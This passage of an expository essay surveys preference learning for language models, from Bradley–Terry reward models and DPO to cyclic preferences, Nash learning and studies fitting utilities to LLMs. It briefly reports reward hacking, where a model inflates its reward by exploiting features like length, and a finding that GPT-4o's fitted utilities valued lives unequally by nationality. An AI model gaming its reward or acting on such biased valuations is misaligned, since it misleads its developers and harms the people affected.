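In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used this model to train simulated robots and game-playing programs from people's comparisons of short video clips. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) trace the standard method for language models back to that work and to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. In this method, developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers, then train a reward model on comparisons, and finally use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with high rewards.

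*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the usual second stage, which trains a reward model on people's comparisons of answers generated by the fine-tuned model. The reward model often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, with an extra layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y. Training adjusts the network to maximise the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the comparisons.

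Since the data only compare answers to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt doesn't change the fit. A reward of 3 may mean an excellent answer to one question and a poor answer to another, so no fixed threshold separates good answers from bad. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* addresses this by returning to the general form of random utility. Its model gives each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, and the probability that A beats B is the probability that A's rating is higher. Labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" anchor the scale. An answer's rating distribution can have two peaks, which is useful when some raters love the answer and others hate it.

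Other reward models write a critique before they judge. For mathematics and code, developers often don't need a reward model, because a program can check the answer or run tests. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) points out that open-ended tasks have no such checker, and developers still depend on learned preferences for them.

### Direct preference optimisation

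Reinforcement learning can drift towards odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned one. If π(y|x) is the chance that the trained model gives answer y, and π_ref(y|x) the reference model's chance, the goal is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and divides by a constant Z(x), so that the probabilities sum to 1.

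Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, solves this relation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards. Developers can put that difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often, and β = 0.5. If A's reward is higher by 1, the best policy gives A about 7.4 times as often as B, since exp(1/0.5) ≈ 7.4. DPO applies the same equation in reverse. A policy that gives A 7.4 times as often as B implies that A's reward is higher by 1, and therefore that raters choose A 73 per cent of the time.

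DPO still assumes that one number per answer explains every comparison. It also has the same problem when choices are unanimous, because the likelihood keeps rising as the policy makes the losing answer rarer. According to Raheja and Pochhi, the penalty on departures from the reference model does not actively constrain DPO during training, which makes overfitting easier. A variant, identity preference optimisation, instead aims for a fixed gap between the winning and losing answers.

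### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

The Bradley–Terry model implies that odds multiply, which can be tested. If A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent of the time, each has odds of 7 to 3. A must then beat C with odds of 49 to 9, or about 84 per cent of the time.

Now suppose C in fact beats A 70 per cent of the time. If all three pairs are compared equally often, each alternative wins half of its comparisons. The best fit gives all three the same score, because the likelihood is highest when each alternative's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The model then predicts 50 per cent for each pair, however much data it is fitted to.

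The fit also depends on which pairs people compare. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the pairs with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. For the cycle, this gives:

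| How often people compare A with C, relative to each other pair | Predicted: A beats B | Predicted: B beats C | Predicted: A beats C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| never | 70% | 70% | 84% |
| half as often | 55% | 55% | 60% |
| equally often | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| twice as often | 46% | 46% | 42% |
| *true probabilities* | *70%* | *70%* | *30%* |

The second row ranks A first and C last, and the fourth row reverses the order, although nobody's preferences have changed. When the true probabilities fit a Bradley–Terry model, the weighting doesn't affect what the program recovers from unlimited data, provided the comparisons connect all the alternatives. If people only compare answers within two separate groups, the comparisons don't determine the scores of one group relative to the other.

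Pukdee and colleagues also show that developers can make the model hold by drawing each winner from a "good" source and each loser, independently, from a "bad" one. An answer's score is then the logarithm of its probability under the good source divided by its probability under the bad source. Suppose the good source gives answer A 60 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, and the bad source does the opposite. A appears as the winner against B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and as the loser with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so A wins 90 per cent of the comparisons between them. The model fits these comparisons exactly, but its scores reflect the difference between the two sources, which may not match people's preferences.

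### Consistent people, cyclic majorities

A reward can rank answers correctly even if the Bradley–Terry probabilities are wrong. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that, of any two answers, the one most people prefer gets the higher reward. They prove that if no comparison is an exact tie, such a reward exists exactly when the majority preferences are transitive, meaning they contain no cycle.

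The Bradley–Terry model can fit comparison data poorly even when a single ranking agrees with every majority. Suppose A beats B 70 per cent of the time, B beats C 70 per cent of the time, and A beats C 60 per cent of the time. The ranking A, B, C agrees with all three majorities. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the same ranking, but it predicts about 60 per cent for the first two pairs and 70 per cent for the third, making A over C the strongest preference when it is the weakest in the data.

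Money-pump arguments give a single agent reason to avoid cyclic preferences, but pooled feedback can be cyclic even when no rater is irrational. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from voting theory, three equal groups of raters rank three answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, the same cycle as with the three flights in the section on weighted goals. A reward model trained on these votes would score the three answers equally, although no rater is indifferent between any two of them.

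When Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three answers at random, about 6 per cent of the draws produced such a cycle. They also prove that, for a fixed number of raters (at least three), the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100 per cent as the number of answers grows. For this proof, they assume that each rater builds a ranking by repeatedly picking one of the remaining answers, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights.

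This second result is a weaker argument against reward models than it looks. Under that assumption, the chance that a random rater puts one answer above another is the first answer's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. The underlying preferences contain no cycles, and the cycles in the theorem arise because a limited panel votes on very many answers. More raters would remove these cycles, except among answers with exactly equal weights, but would not remove the cycle produced by the three groups.

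### Putting answers on a circle

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the single score with a General Preference Model. In its simplest form, each answer gets two numbers, which we can draw as an arrow in a plane. If A has the numbers (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), then

P(A ≻ B) = σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁).

For arrows of length one, the expression in brackets is the sine of the angle from A anticlockwise to B. An answer therefore beats those up to half a turn ahead of it and loses to those behind it. If A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the angle from each answer to the next is 120 degrees, including from C back to A. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.866, and σ(0.866) is about 0.70, so the model reproduces the cycle, with each answer beating the next about 70 per cent of the time. The model also sets a scale factor for each prompt, which adjusts the strength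 of these preferences. With a factor of 2, each answer would beat the next 85 per cent of the time.

Bradley–Terry is the special case in which the second number is always 1, since a₁ × 1 − 1 × b₁ is just a₁ − b₁, the difference between two scores. The model adds up the contributions of its planes, and with enough planes it can represent any pattern of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 among finitely many answers. It also processes each answer only once, so comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 100 passes, while a network that processes answers in pairs needs 4,950.

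Zhang and colleagues tested the General Preference Model on cycles they built from answers with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. In each cycle, the first answer beat the second on one quality, the second beat the third on another, and the third beat the first on yet another. The model predicted every comparison correctly in each of four datasets, while Bradley–Terry models predicted between 50 and 63 per cent correctly. No ranking could exceed 67 per cent, because it must get at least one of the three comparisons in every cycle wrong. The researchers created these cycles by changing the criterion from pair to pair, so the test shows that the model can represent cycles but not how often real raters produce them.

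The evidence from ordinary data is mixed. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two answers, the new model built on the small Gemma-2B-it scored 82.3 per cent, against 74.9 for Bradley–Terry. A later replication found a much smaller gap, 81.0 against 79.8, mainly because its Bradley–Terry model scored higher.

Zhang and colleagues then used both kinds of preference model to train a language model, and had GPT-4 Turbo judge its answers. With the larger preference models and the team's own training method, the General Preference Model raised the win rate from 38.6 to 41.5 per cent. But the average answer also grew from 1,969 to 3,249 tokens, and the length-corrected win rate fell from 40.4 to 39.0 per cent. At least part of the improvement therefore seems to come from the judge's bias towards long answers.

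### Adding a score to the cycle

The replication comes from Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, who combine the two models:

P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part).

The first part of the model ranks answers by an ordinary reward, and the second, a General Preference Model, represents cycles. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and a fourth answer, D, is better than all of them. If the vectors in the second part have length one, its score always lies between −1 and 1. D then beats each of the others at least 88 per cent of the time if its reward is 3 points higher than theirs, whatever the cycle looks like.

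One theorem concerns whether the General Preference Model can, on its own, represent an answer D that beats every member of a preference cycle. One plane is not enough, because D beats only the answers within half a turn ahead of it, and the members of a cycle never all fit within half a turn. Two planes can be enough, with the cycle in the first and D's advantage in the second. But for any fixed number of planes, there is some cycle that the model cannot represent together with an answer that beats all its members.

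The proof of that last claim doesn't fully support the theorem. It repeats the same circle in every plane, and no answer can then beat all the circle's members. But the construction for two planes represents the same cycle in one plane and leaves the other free. The proof therefore shows only that training might arrange the answers badly, and the hybrid's advantage is making a good arrangement easier to find. An experiment with artificial data fits this reading. Both models learned to recognise the dominant answer first and the cycle second, but the hybrid finished the first stage sooner and ended with higher accuracy.

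RewardBench 2 is a harder benchmark in which a model has to find the best of four answers, with a separate set of questions for ties. The average scores were:

| Preference model | Built on Gemma-2B-it | Built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| General Preference Model, one plane | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| General Preference Model, two planes | 56.40 | 69.69 |
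| Hybrid, one plane | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| Hybrid, two planes | 57.12 | 70.67 |

The hybrid's best result beats the best alternative by 1.23 points on Gemma-2B-it and by 0.85 on the larger Llama model. The results have no error bars, and removing a supposedly useful component from one version of the hybrid raised its score by 0.58, so gains of about a point may be partly luck. Huang and colleagues stress the result on ties, but all the scores there are multiples of 1/102, so the lead of 0.98 points amounts to a single question. A benchmark with fixed right answers contains no cycles, so even a real gain would not show that raters have cyclic preferences.

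In the hybrid, some of the ranking can end up in the cyclic part. That part is purely cyclic only if the arrows average to zero, and in a trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). As a result, r does not fully measure an answer's general quality.

When Huang and colleagues used the hybrid to train a language model, they changed the weights of its reward and cyclic parts over three rounds. The first round used only the reward, and even in the last, the cyclic part had only about a quarter of the reward's weight. This schedule usually did better than equal weights, which suggests that most of the useful signal was in the reward's ranking.

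### Aiming for an equilibrium

If no reward represents the preferences, maximising reward no longer makes sense as a training goal. Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, instead treats training as a game between two language models. Each tries to give answers that people prefer to the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither model can do better by changing its policy. *COMAL*, a paper on how to reach this equilibrium, notes that the resulting policy wins at least half the time against any rival.

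In the 70 per cent cycle, the equilibrium policy gives each of the answers A, B and C a third of the time. Against a rival that always answers A, it wins 50 per cent of the time when it answers A, 30 per cent when it answers B and 70 per cent when it answers C, for an average of 50 per cent. A model that always answered A would lose 70 per cent of the time to one that always answered C.

When the cycle is uneven, the equilibrium proportions can be surprising. If A beats B 90 per cent of the time, B beats C 60 per cent and C beats A 60 per cent, the equilibrium policy chooses C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth each. C doesn't beat either option by a large margin, but A would beat a policy that chose C too rarely.

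Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single answer exactly when one answer beats every other by majority. A cycle among weaker answers then makes no difference. In other cases the equilibrium mixes answers, which they present as a way to preserve minority preferences. That protection is limited, because an answer that 51 per cent prefer to each alternative becomes the only answer given, whatever the other 49 per cent prefer. With the three equal groups, everyone gets their favourite a third of the time and their least favourite just as often. If a developer can find out which group a user belongs to, it is better to give that user their favourite.

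The equilibrium is also hard to reach. *COMAL* reports that, even in a simple artificial example, earlier self-play methods either failed to converge or converged to the equilibrium of a modified game, so they lost the 50 per cent guarantee.

### Several scores and what their weights hide

A single reward also does not show why one answer is better. Some reward models score several attributes, such as accuracy and brevity, and combine the scores with weights. Huang and colleagues point out that such models, including ArmoRM from 2024, remain transitive because they still reduce each answer to one number. If that number is a weighted sum, the reward for each prompt is an additive utility, which requires the independence conditions described earlier.

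Umer and colleagues keep the scores separate for longer. They use a General Preference Model with three planes, and for each prompt the language model writes eight answers. The method then:

1. computes, in each plane, how strongly each answer beats the other seven on average;
2. rescales these eight results to have mean 0 and variance 1;
3. multiplies them by a weight for the plane, which depends on the prompt, and adds up the three planes;
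4. makes answers with high totals more likely.

The purpose is to prevent reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting one feature, such as length, while its answers get worse in other ways. A monitor also tracks how much of the variation comes from each plane. If one plane starts to dominate, the method lowers that plane's weight, raises the weights of the others, and limits how far the language model may move.

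Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this method reached a length-corrected win rate of 56.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.9 per cent for similar reinforcement learning with a Bradley–Terry reward. Its answers were also shorter, at 1,600 tokens against 1,893, so length does not explain the gain. But the two methods differ in their preference model, rescaling and monitoring, and the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

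Umer and colleagues prove that an answer that gains on one plane gets a lower total if its weighted losses on the others exceed its weighted gain, which is true of any weighted sum. Any protection the method gives must therefore come from the rescaling and the monitor, and both make the weights harder to interpret. If eight answers differ by 0.01 in accuracy and by 1 in style, rescaling gives both differences the same spread. The weight on accuracy then no longer measures how much a given improvement in accuracy is worth, a problem familiar from swing weights. When the monitor intervenes, the weights also reflect what keeps training stable, which no rater expressed.

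The attributes also need interpretation. Umer and colleagues describe their three planes as roughly helpfulness versus verbosity, factual accuracy versus fluency, and safety versus directness. These names did not come from training, and different comparison data might produce other planes.

Even a weight on a clearly defined attribute can hide disagreement. Suppose half the raters always choose the shorter answer and half always choose the longer one. A model fitted to their pooled comparisons gives length a weight of zero, just as it would if nobody cared about length. Fitting the weights separately for different groups of raters can reveal the disagreement if the developer has recorded who made each comparison.

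## Testing whether choices fit a preference model

A fitting program returns scores even if the chooser has no stable preferences. When three alternatives beat one another in a cycle, the Bradley–Terry fit in the last section gave all three the same score, and nothing in the output revealed the cycle. Researchers therefore test whether the choices have the structure a preference model requires, and whether a fitted model predicts choices left out of the fit.

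### The tests

The most common test is held-out prediction, in which the researcher fits the model to some of the comparisons and counts how many of the rest it predicts correctly. The percentage means little without a baseline, because some pairs are easy to predict. A model based only on the traveller's preference for leaving now would get 36 of the 66 pairs right, and random guesses on the other 30 would raise its score to 77 per cent on average. A high score also doesn't show that the model has the right form. The traveller's lexicographic tree and utility function rank only one pair differently, and a test on ten random pairs would have only a 15 per cent chance of including it.

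Researchers can test transitivity directly by sampling groups of three alternatives and recording how often the choices between pairs form a cycle. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of the groups on average, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. But transitive choices do not show that the chooser cares about the alternatives, because a program that always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet is also transitive.

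People and language models may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so transitivity must also be defined for choice probabilities. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to interpret this variation. The chooser may have a single ranking and make mistakes, but should still choose the higher-ranked option in every pair at least half the time, or 90 per cent of the time under a stricter standard. Or the chooser may have several transitive rankings and use different ones on different occasions.

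Another condition, strong stochastic transitivity, applies when A beats B and B beats C at least half the time. A must then beat C at least as often as the larger of those two percentages. Any model that adds independent errors with the same distribution to fixed scores implies this, including Bradley–Terry. The conditions can give different verdicts:

| A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Single ranking, followed at least half the time | Strong stochastic transitivity | Mixture of rankings |
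| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | passes | passes | passes |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | passes | fails | passes |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | passes | fails | fails |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | fails | fails | passes |

The majority choices in the last row form a cycle, but someone who ranks the alternatives in the order ABC 40 per cent of the time, and BCA, CAB and CBA 20 per cent of the time each, would produce exactly these figures. No mixture of rankings can produce the third row, because if A always beats B and B always beats C, every ranking in the mixture puts A above C, so A should never lose to C.

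Monotonicity means that improving an alternative never makes the agent less likely to choose it. If the traveller prefers flying for €130 to driving, they should also prefer flying for €100 to driving. Invariance tests change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order, labels or wording of the options. Researchers also compare stated preferences with behaviour. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) cites research on house buyers who may say they want larger lots but buy smaller ones.

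### Cycles in people's choices

Amos Tversky published the best-known experiment on cycles in human choices in 1969. The first of its five gambles offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the chances as shaded parts of a disc, which made neighbouring gambles look almost equally likely to win. Tversky picked eight of 18 students because their first answers suggested cycles, then showed them every pair of gambles 20 times. Most of them tended to choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles but the better odds between the first and the last. A rule that ignores small differences, like the earlier €20 rule for flights, produces this pattern.

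Later analyses weakened the evidence. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found a statistically significant violation for only one of the eight students. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that a cycle in someone's majority choices does not show that the person ever had a cyclic preference (the last row of the table explains why). They re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, using mixtures of rankings as the standard, and found much of the evidence consistent with transitive preferences.

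Michael Birnbaum objected that this test uses only the average for each pair. Someone who follows one cycle half the time and the reverse cycle the other half chooses each alternative in 50 per cent of its comparisons, and so passes the test without ever having a transitive ranking. To detect this, researchers have to check which answers occur together on the same occasion.

### Reversals and decoys

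Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that the form of a question can reverse a preference. They paired gambles of similar average value, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. In their first experiment, 173 students chose between the gambles in six pairs and later named a selling price for each gamble. Of these students, 127 set a higher price on the riskier gamble in a pair every time they had chosen the safer one.

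The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that participants had too little reason to answer carefully, so they repeated the experiment with real money in 1979. One pair of gambles was a 35/36 chance of winning $4 (otherwise losing $1) and an 11/36 chance of winning $16 (otherwise losing $1.50). Each is worth about $3.85 on average. Participants who chose the safer gamble in a pair priced the other one higher about 70 per cent of the time with real money, and 56 per cent without.

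Such a reversal may not be a cycle, because people may misprice the gambles. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1990 by adding choices between the gambles and fixed sums of money. They attributed only about 10 per cent of reversals to intransitive choices and about two thirds to people overpricing the long shot. People seem to focus more on the prize when they name a price, since both are amounts of money.

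A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one other option, the target, but not worse than the rest. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto asked students to choose between products such as beers and cars, with or without a decoy. The decoy raised the target's share by about nine percentage points on average. This result conflicts with every random utility model whose scores and errors do not depend on which options are present, because in such a model adding an option can never raise another option's share.

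Replications have been mixed. In 2014 Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported 91 attempts to produce the effect, only 11 of which produced it reliably. Shane Frederick and colleagues found that it mostly disappeared when people saw or tried the products instead of reading numbers. Huber and colleagues replied that a decoy works only on people who notice that it is worse than the target and who don't already have a strong preference.

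### Preferences built while answering

Slovic and others concluded that even people who answer sincerely often construct a preference while answering, instead of retrieving one they already have. When asked for a price, people may start from the prize and adjust downwards. When asked to choose, they may look for a reason, such as better odds. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that people also struggle to put their preferences into words for an AI agent. They often misjudged whether an agent would choose better for them using their written instructions or their earlier choices.

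Plott proposed instead that people discover their preferences through practice and feedback. An experiment by Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu, published in 1990, supports this for preference reversals. The experimenters ran a money pump on participants whose prices contradicted their choices, and the reversals largely disappeared within a few rounds. But this does not show that the participants discovered preferences they already had, because practice might only have taught them to be consistent.

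Under both views, some preferences can be stable. Almost everyone prefers the cheaper of two identical tickets, however the question is put. Preferences tend to be unstable when attributes conflict and neither option is clearly better, which is also when a preference model would be most useful. This is another reason to use more than one method of questioning, as with attribute weights, and to treat a comparison as unresolved when the answers contradict each other.

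### Utilities fitted to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied several of these tests to 23 language models. They drew pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and made the models choose "A" or "B". They showed each pair in both orders and combined the answers. They then fitted a random utility model in which some outcomes could have larger errors than others.

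In larger models, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately, and the utility of a gamble was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. Preference cycles fell below 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Among the disturbing results, GPT-4o's utilities implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life.

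Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) found the same trend when models had to carry out the task they chose. Across 20 models, the more capable ones had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. For tasks of similar length, models were usually more likely to pick the shorter version of a dull task, such as sorting words alphabetically, than the shorter version of a creative one, such as inventing metaphors.

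### When a better option wins less often

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes is too easy. They took outcomes from the same list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better variations of each, which together with the original form a seven-step "value ladder". They kept 100 ladders after checks by people and by GPT-5.5. They then had each model choose between every step and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the steps of one ladder over one statement.

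A curve passes the strict monotonicity test if it never falls from one step to the next. A separate test checks for a statistically significant trend across the steps.

| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning | Curves with a significant trend, without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
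| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time on average. GPT-5.4 did so 99 per cent of the time even without reasoning. The models therefore recognised the better step, and the failures appeared only when each step was compared with something else.

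A curve can fail without creating a cycle, so these results conflict less with the low cycle rates than they seem to. If a model picks step 4 over a rival statement in 19 of 20 trials and step 5 in 18, the curve fails, but both steps still beat the rival. Chance can also make a curve fail. If the true probability of winning rises from 50 to 60 per cent between two steps, the observed win rate would still fall about one time in five with 20 independent trials per step. Ajayi and colleagues used a setting that removes most random variation and report that most choices were decisive, so chance probably explains only some of the failures.

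Strict monotonicity can also make a model look better than it is, because flat curves pass the test. A model that picks the ladder's statement every time, no matter how bad the step is, gets a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves. In all three versions of GPT-5.4, reasoning raised the share of curves that never fall but lowered the share with a significant trend. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from the models responding less to the steps.

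The studies disagree about the effect of scale. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, while Mazeika and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found more coherence in more capable models. But those two studies counted cycles rather than falls in a curve. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models on the output of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

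### Labels, order and unwanted options

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave 12 models choices between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its risk. Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. When two choices implied a third, the models made that third choice 86 to 100 per cent of the time. All 12 were risk-averse, to differing degrees. These results are consistent with the high accuracy on direct comparisons in the ladder study.

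Buchanan and Foster first corrected for the position of the options. When both options were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models picked one label more than 95 per cent of the time on average. This bias is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it could decide the choice between two that are almost equally good.

They also added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. Adding it should not change the odds between those two, but it did in every model. The average score corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15 for Gemma 4 (31B) and about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 (8B). This is not quite a decoy test, because the added portfolio was worse than both originals and was not obviously meant to make either one look better. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not.

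*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) put models in the role of a travel agent and found that the preferences inferred from their choices depended strongly on the information about the user in the prompt. A booking program might therefore value a sea view differently after an unrelated change to the prompt.

### One noisy ranking or several

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain the cycles. They had seven open-weight models compare jokes, people in Moral Machine dilemmas, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly all cases, the violations of strong stochastic transitivity were larger than independent, identically distributed noise could explain. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than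 a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

They then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own ranking. On held-out pairs, the mixture predicted choices as well as or better than a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains for half-lives and moral dilemmas. However, several rankings can reflect inconsistency about facts rather than several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, ranked Denver third by population in two parts of its mixture and 41st in the largest part.

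The result doesn't rule out every model with a single ranking. The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted lets the size of the error differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and normally distributed errors with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. A then beats B 92 per cent of the time, B beats C 63 per cent of the time, and A beats C only 74 per cent of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the model has a single ranking. Such a model still cannot produce a cycle of majority choices like the one about the athlete.

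Wasson and colleagues found much less support for mixtures. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, for every pair of seven principles such as fairness and loyalty. Testing each model at six levels of severity and in both orders gave 60 sets of choices. Of these, 36 fitted a single ranking at the 50 per cent standard, 8 fitted one at the 90 per cent standard, and 13 fitted a mixture.

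This partly reflects a difference in method. A mixture can predict better than a single ranking and still be wrong in detail. Wasson and colleagues read the exact probabilities from the models' output, so even a small violation counted as a failure. Chawla and colleagues compared prediction errors on data pooled from four wordings and both orders, so parts of their mixtures may reflect wording or order. Wording and order cannot be the whole explanation, because the violations remained when both were held fixed.

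Combining answers can also create a ranking that the model never used. In the moral study, reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all severities and orders, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. For three of them, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Combining orders would also make a model that always picks the first option look indifferent. The low cycle rates in *Utility Engineering* come from combined orders, so they cannot show that a model ranks outcomes the same way in each order.

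### From choices to conduct

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared models' answers to general questions with their choices in specific scenarios. The probability of following a given principle differed between the two by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Not every difference is an inconsistency, because some scenarios changed the details of the question. For example, one general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, while one of the scenarios involved sacrificing two. Wang and colleagues add that the scenarios were hypothetical, so they did not show what a model does when its choice has consequences.

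Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether fitted utilities affect the quality of a model's work. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices across seven models. Many of the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, which can make comparisons easy, but accuracy was 92.1 per cent even for political policies. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

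| What the researchers changed in the prompt | How often that version won |
| --- | --- |
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The difference between high- and low-ranked outcomes was no larger than chance would produce. The judges could detect better work, since appeals for effort improved it in 25 of 28 model-task combinations. Letting the models reason before writing essays did not help either. The result does not contradict the 94.4 per cent accuracy, because that figure measures how well a model's choices can be predicted, not how well the model works to bring about the outcomes it picks.

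### What a good fit shows

Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another. By this definition, a model has preferences if its choices are predictable, whatever happens inside it. Economists often treat people the same way. People also fail many of the tests above, and few would conclude from the 1971 reversals that the students had no preferences. Passing every test therefore cannot be a requirement for having preferences, since no person would meet it.

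However, a utility function explains little about why an agent chooses as it does, since even the alphabetical program has one. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that fitted utilities are not desires of the kind that would motivate a person or an animal. Their experiment is good evidence against one role that desires play, but preferences can guide conduct in other ways. A writer may care which charity receives the prize money and write equally well for either. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

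Mazeika and colleagues trained simple linear models to predict the fitted utilities from a language model's internal activations, and the predictions were more accurate for larger language models. This shows that the activations contain information about the ranking, but not that the model uses it to choose.

I think the fairest reading is that a good fit supports a claim about the kind of choice tested, and that broader claims need further evidence:

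| Claim | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| A ranking summarises the agent's answers | held-out accuracy well above a simple baseline, and few cycles |
| The ranking does not depend on how the options appear | similar results for each order and wording, before any averaging |
| The ranking extends to better and worse versions of the options | choices that respond to improvements and do not reverse |
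| The ranking guides conduct | choices with real consequences, or effects on other behaviour |

Language models currently do well on the first claim and poorly on the second. A developer who wants a model to book trips can run every important comparison in both orders and in several wordings. If the preferred trip changes with the order, the program should treat the pair as unranked and ask the traveller.
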